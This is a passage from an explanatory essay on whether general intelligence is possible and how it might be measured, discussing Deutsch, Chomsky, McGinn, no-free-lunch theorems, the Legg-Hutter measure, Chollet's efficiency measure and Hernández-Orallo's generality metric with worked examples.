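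Armstrong also wondered whether there might be a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem, one that applied to most environments and not only to all of them together. He didn't claim to have a proof. He named some ways round the problem, such as linking many specialists together or building a mind that is good at writing programs for particular jobs, but wasn't sure that either would work. He noted that people with computers are more general than people without them, and so are institutions, but both still have blind spots. He remained convinced that general intelligence is possible, but thought it might be much harder to achieve than people imagined.

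The historical argument is weaker now than it was in 2014. A single language model can write software and answer questions about mathematics and law. In remarks reported by Hindustan Times, LeCun grants that such models are strong in these fields but denies that they understand the physical world.

A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a different difficulty. Humans have specialised in hundreds or thousands of domains, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution could produce a specialist in any of them. The commenter asked how this was possible if a general mind that then specialises is a poor way to succeed in a domain. These domains also pose a difficulty for Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that we adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. Either we do well at chemical engineering even though it lies outside that range, or the range is so wide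 that "specialised" is a strange word for our abilities.

Armstrong replied that humans do badly on every measure of intelligence that isn't built around humans, but that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", especially when each generation can add to the knowledge of the last. The commenter thought this made superhuman general intelligence look easier to build, since even a poor general intelligence had achieved so much. Armstrong answered that this conclusion would need a stronger claim, that a little more understanding and planning would take a mind much further, and he wasn't sure that was true.

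## The view that humans can in principle understand anything

LeCun and Armstrong compare human abilities with the range of possible tasks and find them narrow. David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks this comparison misses what is special about people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that the kind of generality that matters has a threshold, that humans have crossed it, and that no mind could go further. A superintelligent machine or an alien might think faster and remember more than we do, but we could in principle understand anything it could.

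This is what Deutsch means when he calls humans "universal explainers". He defines an explanation as an account of what exists and of how and why it behaves as it does, and he thinks a good one is hard to change without spoiling it. In Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in different gods and quarrels and account for winter just as well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to change, because a different tilt would give the wrong lengths of day. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

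### Jumps to universality

Deutsch takes the idea of a threshold from other systems. A page on an NYU website summarises his example of numerals. Many civilisations had symbols only up to the highest number their users could imagine. The standard Roman symbols stop at M, for a thousand, so a Roman who wanted to write a million needed either a thousand Ms or a new symbol. The Indian numerals we use need only ten symbols to write any number, because the value of a digit depends on its place. Deutsch calls a change like this, in which a modest improvement removes a limit, a "jump to universality".

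Computers made a similar jump. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gave the example of a washing machine. Fifty years ago its circuits could only run a washing machine. Now it contains a general-purpose chip, because programming a cheap chip costs less than designing a special circuit. Pinker, a psychologist, replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. Both were right, because with enough memory the chip could calculate every frame of a game, but far too slowly for anyone to enjoy it.

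Deutsch also thinks that universal systems have to be digital, according to Big Think's *Turing, and Constructor Theory, and The Logic of Universal Survivors*. A long calculation with digits can stay accurate because a slightly crooked 7 is still copied as a 7, whereas errors add up when someone copies the length of a line a thousand times by eye.

He guesses that human creativity arrived in one such jump. He knows of no plausible argument for levels of universality between a narrow program and a person, so he tentatively assumes there are none. He therefore expects any AI that really thinks to be a person in the same sense that we are.

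But Indian numerals are universal only for whole numbers. People had to add fractions or a decimal point to write a half, and no finite string of digits gives the square root of two exactly. A system can have no upper limit and still leave things out, just as someone could list even numbers forever without reaching 3. Even if humans can produce new explanations forever, there might be some they never reach.

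### What it means to be Turing-complete

The argument that human brains are universal depends on an idea from the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a strip of paper divided into squares, reading one square at a time. It has a small number of internal states and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

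For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps.

Turing showed that a single table can do the job of any other. His universal machine reads a description of another machine from its strip and then does what that machine would do. A system is Turing-complete if it can do the same, given unlimited memory and time. Deutsch extends this to physics. In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, he says that a computer can in principle emulate everything the laws of physics require objects to do, in as much detail as we like. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever a brain does.

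Hassabis relied on the same idea in his dispute with LeCun. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, are "approximate Turing Machines". They are approximate because their memory is finite. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper comes closer to a Turing machine, which Turing modelled on a human clerk doing calculations by hand.

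Being able to run any program is a low bar, however. Rule 110 is a system made of a row of black and white squares that all update at the same time. A white square turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black square turns white if both its neighbours are black, and all other squares stay the same. Matthew Cook proved that this system is Turing-complete, which means it can run any program if it has the right starting pattern and a long enough row. Yet hardly anyone would say that the row understands the world.

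Hassabis's claim is also about learning, which Turing-completeness doesn't explain. It guarantees that a suitable program exists for every computable task, but someone or something still has to find it. Deutsch agreed with Pinker about this. He told Walker's audience that a universal machine comes with almost none of the knowledge it needs, and that creating this knowledge is the real problem.

The argument also doesn't separate humans from other animals. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch said that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. On this view, the two species differ much less in their hardware than in their programs. Deutsch therefore needs a reason other than the universality of the hardware to think that the human program is universal.

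### Slow learners

Deutsch's threshold is all-or-nothing, so anyone without serious brain damage should be past it. Patel told him that 21% to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they have trouble with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch said in principle they could. He thinks a difficulty so common must come from people's ideas and interests rather than their hardware. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, while some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

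Patel then asked why identical twins who grow up in different families have such similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answered that adoptive parents may be responding to something about the children that no one has identified. This is possible, but almost any unidentified trait would explain the correlation equally well, which is the fault Deutsch finds in myths about winter. His view doesn't depend on this answer, because people could inherit large differences in how fast they learn and still all be able to reach the same ideas eventually, though some might need much longer than a lifetime.

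### From computing to understanding

Suppose a mind performs 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and a person works through its program on paper at one operation a second. The person would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to simulate one second of the mind's thought. Simulating seven and a half minutes of thought would take longer than the universe has existed.

If eight billion people shared the work and it divided perfectly, they would finish that one second in about a day and a half, with each person doing 125,000 small steps, such as adding two numbers and passing on the result. But if the mind had just thought of a correct theory of consciousness, none of them would know what the theory was.

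The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers convince Chinese speakers that he understands the language. Some philosophers reply that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't understand it, and Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand.

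Deutsch distinguishes understanding from computing, which is why he needs the idea of a universal explainer. He also distinguishes understanding from prediction. He told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function that no one could evaluate, we could still write it as f(x) and learn about its properties.

His argument that we can in principle understand anything has two parts. First, a faster mind or one with more memory has no permanent advantage, because we could use the same technology to speed up and extend our own thinking. Second, no idea requires a special kind of brain tissue that we lack. Any such tissue could only be another computer, so an artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain would work just as well.

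Computers already help people understand things they could not have worked out alone. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why these cases cover every possible map, although no one keeps all the cases in mind.

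The difficult case for Deutsch is a true theory that can't be understood one part at a time. An example would be a law with a million conditions, each of which depends on all the others, so that any summary of it is badly wrong. A much larger mind might understand it as easily as we understand a sentence. People could store the law on a disk, use it to make predictions and check any line of it, and still not see why it holds. No one knows whether the world contains laws like this. Physicists have found many short laws, but minds like ours would find the short ones first.

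Deutsch could answer that people might enlarge their brains until the law fitted. But this changes the claim from what humans can understand to what they could turn themselves into, and he already thinks that enough surgery could turn an ape into something with a human mind. Humans might work out how to transform themselves, whereas apes would need someone else to do it. That ability would be a remarkable kind of generality, but claiming that humans have it is weaker than claiming that the human mind has no limits.

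### Ruthenis on humans and animals

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of AI, also thinks that generality is all-or-nothing, and tries to say exactly what animals lack. In Ruthenis's account, a general mind must be able to build a model of anything new, including abstract things, and plan with that model before it has any practice.

Someone who had forgotten everything about noughts and crosses, but was told the rules and given an hour to think, would probably easily beat a machine that moves at random. They could see from the rules alone that the centre square is on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so the centre is a good place to start. An animal that comes across a new fruit, by contrast, has to taste it to learn whether it is worth eating.

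Ruthenis's other evidence is that humans can make sense of every animal. If all minds were specialised in their own ways, we might regularly see octopuses do things that worked out well for them for reasons no human could discover, but we don't. There is also surprisingly little else in the world that people have tried and completely failed to understand.

Critics reply that a person who learns a game from its rules uses much more than a planning algorithm. Someone has to state the rules in a language, and the learner already has ideas such as "turn" and "win" that came from other people. An animal might plan in much the same way but have far fewer ideas to plan with. These critics think any sharp threshold, such as Turing-completeness, is so low that many animals have passed it, and that humans pulled ahead gradually as language let them accumulate ideas.

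Patel's example of a cat supports them. The cat climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do this. Patel thinks it has a limited form of creativity. Deutsch says the cat's genes supply a program sophisticated enough to deal with branches, which happens to work on door handles too. He adds that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no idea of briefly making things worse to get free. But he could attribute nearly any clever thing an animal does to a genetic program, so examples like the cat are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

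The octopus argument is also weaker than it looks, because it suggests only that we are more general than octopuses, which few people doubt. To find out whether there is anything we can't understand, we would have to compare ourselves with a mind more general than our own. If a chimpanzee could reason about generality and had met only mice, it might also conclude that it was fully general.

A threshold can also exist without any new mechanism. Suppose each new idea leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. If *r* is less than 1, one initial idea produces an average total of 1/(1 − *r*) ideas, including itself.

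| Further ideas from each idea (*r*) | Total ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A tiny improvement can take a species from a hundred ideas to an endless supply. Humans and chimpanzees might differ in this way even if their brains work on the same principles, and the improvement might owe as much to speech and writing as to the brain. This would account for the jump Deutsch describes, but it wouldn't show that humans can understand everything, because an endless supply of ideas can still leave some out, just as the even numbers leave out the odd ones.

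### Whether a superintelligence could do more than go faster

Some people accept that machines will become far more intelligent than humans but doubt that the gap will resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees. They compare what whole civilisations could do given enough time. Chimpanzees will never do physics or computer science unless they evolve into something else, but it is much harder to name a useful thing that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation could never do before the end of the universe. A machine might solve in a week a problem that would take mathematicians centuries, but the mathematicians would eventually solve it too.

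The lack of examples of things humans can't understand is weak evidence that there are none, because we would expect it whether or not such things exist. A chimpanzee couldn't name quantum mechanics as something it can't understand. Defenders of the argument reply that human languages can describe problems we can't yet solve, such as open questions in physics. That makes us different from chimpanzees, but being able to describe a problem doesn't guarantee that we can solve it.

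Being slower can also mean that humans never solve some problems. If a machine needed a billion years to solve a problem and humans were a thousand times slower, humans would need a trillion years, and they might well run out of energy or go extinct first.

### Problems, mysteries and cognitive closure

Several philosophers and scientists think that human understanding has permanent limits. Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its structure restricts which ideas it can entertain. He thought that any mind must have some structure, since objects without it, such as bricks, don't learn anything. He found it hard to see how a mind could have structure without having limits. This would apply even to a mind with no modules.

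The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which humans can make progress on, and mysteries, which are beyond us. Because children learn to talk from patchy evidence, he infers that they are born expecting languages to take certain forms. These expectations would make it hard or impossible for them to learn a language with a very different form naturally. He thinks our talent for science is similar, in that whatever helps us hit on good theories also prevents others from occurring to us. He compares us with a rat that can learn its way through many mazes but would never learn one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on).

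Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in a 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to understand that thing. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious. He argues that we can't find this property by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not our neurons. He also argues that we can't find it by examining brains, because we observe only matter arranged in space, and theories based on those observations will introduce only more things of the same kind.

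Deutsch calls such claims "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch says computers will remove the obstacle if it is speed or memory. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is imagining a realm that only superhumans can explain, and we might as well return to myths like Persephone's. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why, because otherwise they could say it about anything.

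This is a good objection to Rees's suggestion, because Rees gives no reason to expect a limit in one place rather than another. It works less well against McGinn, who does give a reason and insists that the missing property is natural. Something can be beyond one kind of mind without being magical, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. But McGinn's reason is open to doubt, because physicists have introduced ideas such as quantum spin that are very unlike anything we can see, and it isn't clear why people who study the brain could never do the same.

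Deutsch's opponents can be equally sweeping. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls his hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible "delusional thinking". Past predictions that we would never know something have sometimes been badly wrong. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn what the stars are made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were identifying elements in stars from their light. But Comte thought we couldn't get the evidence, which is different from Chomsky and McGinn's view that some ideas are beyond human minds.

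### How we might notice a closed topic

Deutsch concedes that no experiment could prove his view wrong. Some observations could still make it more or less likely. Suppose a machine developed a theory, made accurate predictions with it, and then spent decades trying to teach it to able people, using every method anyone could think of. If they never got beyond reciting it, although other machines learned it easily, that would be evidence for closure, though Deutsch could blame the teaching or ask for more time. If people regularly learned such theories well enough to extend them without the machine's help, that would count in his favour.

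Without a teacher of this kind, a closed topic would be hard to recognise. If we couldn't form the question, we wouldn't notice that an answer was missing. If we could form it but not answer it, it would look like any unsolved problem that someone might solve next year. We might also have a false answer that satisfied us, as the story of Persephone may have satisfied many Greeks.

Chomsky's rat, which can't grasp prime numbers, would experience a prime-number maze as a series of unpredictable turns. We may likewise be mistaking some regularities for chance, as LeCun suggested about the motion of molecules in a gas. A machine could reveal such a regularity by repeatedly predicting what looks like noise under our best theories, and we could check its predictions even if we never understood how it made them.

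## Whether generality can be put on a single scale

LeCun and Hassabis agree about much of what people can and can't do, but disagree about which tasks to count and how much each one matters. Anyone who wants to rank minds by generality on a single scale has to settle both points. Counting every possible task equally, which is the obvious way to be fair, gives every learner the same score.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

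Suppose three pictures, A, B and C, each have a correct label, either "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels for A and B and has to guess the label for C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the pictures. In the table, one learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and the other always guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | Guesses the same as B | Guesses the opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
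| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer one would do no better. If a learner sees that A is "yes" and B is "no", only two of the eight labellings are still possible. C is "yes" in one and "no" in the other, so any guess about C is right once and wrong once. The same is true for every other pair of labels.

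David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that, averaged over all yes-or-no problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about methods that search for the best option. Researchers call these "no free lunch" theorems because a method that gains on some problems must lose as much on others.

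One learner can be more general than another only if some labellings are more likely than others, and usually some are. For example, if the pictures are three photographs of one animal and the question is whether it is a cat, the labels will tend to agree. If "all yes" and "all no" each occur 40% of the time and the other six labellings share the remaining 20% equally, the learner that copies B's label is right about 87% of the time and its rival only about 13%.

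### Learning in a world with regularities

Kolmogorov complexity measures how regular something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no program much shorter than the string itself.

Very few possible strings have regularities. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string, and at most one in about 500,000 by a program at least 20 bits shorter. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody can learn anything.

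Goldblum and colleagues checked whether real data look like this. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in collections of tables and photographs, then used the predictions to store the labels in less space. This would be practically impossible if the labels were random, but it worked for most of the collections.

They also tested whether regularities in one domain help with another. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, on tables of data about things like clicks on advertisements and flight delays. They arranged each table's entries as if they were pixels, although neighbouring entries had no special connection. The networks still learned to make good predictions about new cases. They seem to have a broader bias towards simple patterns, which is useful in many domains. GPT-3, an early large language model,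 showed a similar bias when it generated sequences of numbers, and so did untrained language models.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one learner can do well on a wide range of real problems if it can represent complicated patterns but is biased toward simple ones. They add that a program can try several learning methods, check each on data it has set aside, and keep the best with little downside. This answers part of Armstrong's worry that linking many specialists might not work, at least where such checks are possible.

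But the data in these experiments came from people, who rarely compile a table unless they expect to find a pattern in it. The results show that many problems humans care about share regularities, but not how much weight each problem should have when we compare humans with other minds.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

One way to choose the weights is to make simple environments count for more. Legg and Hutter (2007) do this in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

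Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
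- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after weighting.

In one of their example environments, someone keeps tossing two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. It wins both coins when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

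The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in an environment's program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them.

This weighting heavily penalizes specialists. Suppose a 20-bit program could describe chess, though it would really take far more bits. An agent that played chess perfectly but earned no reward in any other environment would score about 0.000001. An agent that earned half the reward in a single 5-bit environment would score 1/64, or about 0.016, which is over 16,000 times as much.

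Legg and Hutter therefore give Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a simple agent that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. This agent still misses some easy patterns. For example, if an environment rewards only actions that differ from the previous one, the agent needs to remember its previous action, and a version that remembers the last two steps can find the pattern. Another version, which also plans two steps ahead, will climb a slide to get the larger reward for sliding down, while the simpler agents mostly rest at the bottom for a small, immediate reward.

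Legg and Hutter weren't sure where humans belong on this scale. They described the brain as "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from our own sense organs, and they wondered whether some learning programs might rival it. So LeCun could be right about humans on this scale. That fits Hassabis's complaint that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. A tester could still estimate an agent's score by running the agent in a random sample of environments.

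The weights are more controversial. They depend on an environment's complexity, whereas Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use difficulty to measure generality. An environment that takes an enormous program to describe can still be easy, if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity to reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their comparison of minds across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

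Legg and Hutter describe a case in which Occam's razor leads to disaster. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds any sensible person says yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence. Their weights reflect a view about which bets are good in general, so someone who expected a different kind of world could reasonably reject the resulting ranking.

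### How the choice of reference machine can reorder minds

The length of a program depends on its language. One language might have a single command for setting up a game of chess, while another might need thousands of lines. The formula therefore needs a fixed language, which is provided by Legg and Hutter's "reference machine", the universal Turing machine that runs the programs.

Changing the machine can greatly reduce an environment's weight, even though the increase in complexity is limited. Any universal machine can run programs written for another with the help of a translation program, so if the translator is 100 bits long, no environment becomes more than 100 bits more complex. But each added bit halves the environment's weight, so 100 bits could reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

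Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how far this can distort the ranking. In one environment, the agent's first action earns it either the maximum reward forever or nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that takes the right first action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

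"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", which Hutter co-wrote, shows that the Legg-Hutter measure he helped create is "entirely subjective", because scores depend on the choice of reference machine. It proves that some machine will put almost any agent close to the top, even one that does nothing. Some machine will also give a score close to zero to AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the maximum score on its own reference machine. One could therefore choose a machine on which a chimpanzee outscores every human.

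Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose such a strange machine in practice, but no one has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily each machine can simulate the others, but the calculation had no solution. Accepting only machines whose programs are easy to translate for some standard machine would still require choosing the standard.

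Some choices of language may still be much more sensible than others. Most people would reject a language with a special command for rewarding chimpanzees, but they would be relying on their existing view of which tasks should count, which the formula was supposed to replace.

### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a learner acquires new skills within a stated range of tasks, which he calls its scope, rather than looking for a scale that covers all tasks. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests based on his work, quotes the full definition, which also accounts for the learner's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how different the new tasks are from those it has met before.

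Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has practised for ten years and the other for six months. If they started with the same knowledge, the second learned more efficiently and is more intelligent by this measure. A program would get less credit for the same skill if its makers had supplied it with thousands of opening moves played by grandmasters, or if it had trained on nearly every test position. Deep Blue gets little credit for beating Kasparov, because most of its skill came from its programmers.

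Legg and Hutter's formula also favours agents that learn quickly, since they start collecting rewards sooner. But Legg and Hutter don't think the definition of intelligence should take account of computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they point out, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. This is consistent with Chollet's measure, which would score the rat higher only if it needed less experience or built-in knowledge.

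Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness to explain why the scope matters. Some people are fitter than others all round, and good runners are often good swimmers too. But the human body isn't fit for every environment, since we can't fly or breathe under water. Chollet thinks our minds have similar limits. People can pack two-dimensional shapes together quite well, three-dimensional ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one. He therefore calls humans general only within the range of tasks found in human life.

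LeCun could accept all of these facts and still describe humans as specialised. His objection that people choose the list of tasks to suit themselves also applies to Chollet's measure, although Chollet is open about having chosen a human scope. Because of that scope, we can't use his measure to determine whether another mind is more general than ours. A machine that learned all our tasks from half as many examples would be more intelligent within the human scope. To find out whether it was also more general, we would need to look at tasks outside that scope and decide how much they mattered.

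Others question whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises Chollet's definition but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" comes down to learning efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that his ARC-AGI tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. New tests could fix the second problem without changing the definition.

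### Kelly and "strange intelligence"

Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks there is no single scale of intelligence. In his WIRED article *The AI Cargo Cult*, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale. No one has any evidence that such an order exists. According to Kelly, a squirrel can remember for years exactly where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways.

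He also argues that a mind can't be the best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs adequately but none very well. Machines can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but after two centuries of industry, still no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same to be true of mental tasks.

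A blog post in reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that no mind can excel at everything but argues that a machine would need to beat us only at the tasks that matter for predicting and changing the world. The human brain also has to run on little energy and fit through a birth canal, so a machine without these constraints could give up things it doesn't need. This reply depends on a choice of weights, because it gives no weight to abilities that don't affect power over the world. That is reasonable if we want to know whether a machine could be dangerous, but a biologist comparing squirrels with whales would want different weights.

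The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026) that every way of weighting tasks is arbitrary. Someone could list all kinds of task, weight them, and calculate that a mind has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible list would give a very different number. They also ask why we don't use apes as the standard for general intelligence. Humans can't hover in mid-air and dodge softballs, and we can achieve our goals in only a tiny part of the universe. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or the Earth's crust.

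Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it works like ours and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side, sometimes within the same domain. For example, some programs recognise objects in photographs very reliably but mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. They think that mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle proves only that a program has a blind spot, as optical illusions show that we do. The mistake might prove that the program was far less intelligent than us if intelligence were a single quantity.

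Yet they grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So some comparisons of generality give the same result under nearly every reasonable choice of weights, even if no single scale can rank all minds.

### Comparisons that don't depend on the weights

If one mind can do everything another can and at least one thing more, it is more general however we weight the tasks, as long as every task has some weight. This rule gives only a partial ordering, because it doesn't rank two minds when each can do something the other can't. It does rank all four of Yudkowsky's coin predictors.

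| Task | Mind P | Mind Q | Mind R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning languages | Yes | No | No |
| Sensing electric fields | No | No | Yes |

P is more general than Q under any weighting, but whether P is more general than R depends on the weights. If all four tasks count equally, P leads R three to two. If sensing electric fields has half the total weight and the other three tasks share the rest equally, R leads two-thirds to one-half. P's lead over R is fairly secure, because R overtakes it only if sensing electric fields counts for more than tools and languages combined.

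The list of tasks still needs a limit, because no mind can meet the condition if we count every computable environment. For any two minds that would at some point act differently, there is an environment that rewards the first mind's choice forever and gives nothing for the second's, and another that does the reverse. Leike and Hutter use environments like these to prove that no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Excluding complicated environments doesn't solve the problem, because environments like these need little memory. We have to exclude tasks that reward a choice merely because a particular mind would make it, which again requires judging which tasks count.

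Suppose we do that and compare humans with chimpanzees. People can learn a huge range of things no chimpanzee has ever learned, but the condition also requires that people can do everything chimpanzees can. Chimpanzees climb trees much faster than we do. If the task is to match their speed, humans fail it, but if it is only to get up the tree, most healthy people can learn to do it.

Some mental tasks raise the same difficulty. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that, after seeing five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could touch their positions in order more accurately than university students. Two years later, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people had reached about the same accuracy with practice. Humans therefore seem to fail the condition if we count only what they can do without practice, but they pass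 on this task if we count what they can learn.

Nobody has listed everything a chimpanzee can learn and then tried to teach it all to people, so there may be other exceptions. Tools would remove some of them, just as a notebook would let a person keep track of several thousand acorns. Even if a few remained, chimpanzees would be more general only if those few tasks outweighed languages, farming, medicine and everything else that only people can learn. The conclusion that humans are more general is therefore about as secure as it could be without meeting the condition exactly.

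Another mind could be more general than ours in the same slightly imperfect way. For example, a machine could be able to learn everything humans can except how to recognise faces, and also a thousand useful things that no human could learn. It wouldn't meet the condition, but anyone who ranked it below us would have to value recognising faces more than those thousand things combined.

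## Measuring breadth separately from ability

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort tasks by difficulty instead of subject to try to make their measure of generality depend less on the choice and weighting of tasks. They define a fully general mind as one that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

In their example, two agents, A and B, take six tests of four questions each, and both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly. A gets two or three right on every test, while B gets full marks on three tests, three out of four on another, and nothing on the remaining two. They consider B more general, even though A's more even scores make it look that way. A gets every question in one subject wrong, including the easy ones, whereas B does well on easy questions and fails only as they get harder. Sorting the questions by difficulty shows A's gap without anyone having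 to decide what the subjects are.

### How the measure works

The measure starts from an agent characteristic curve, which plots the share of tasks an agent solves, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. Three quantities come from this curve:

- Capability is the area under it: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh. M is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks.
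- Generality is the reciprocal of spread: Γ = 1/S.

Three hypothetical agents, Nora, Omar and Priya, face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. Nora solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. Omar solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Priya fails everything up to 5 and solves everything above it. All three have a capability of 5.

Nora's M is 12.5, so her spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. Spread is always zero for an agent that solves everything up to a limit. Omar's M is 25, which gives a spread of √(50 − 25) = 5. Priya's M is 37.5, and her spread is √(75 − 25), or about 7.07.

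| | Solves | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Omar | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Priya | Everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column rates generality on a scale from −1 to +1. The baseline is the squared spread of an agent with the same capability whose success doesn't depend on difficulty. It equals Ψ(q − Ψ), where q is the highest difficulty, and here it is 25. To get an agent's generality, we subtract its squared spread from the baseline and divide the result by the baseline. Nora's squared spread is 0 and Priya's is 50, so they score +1 and −1.

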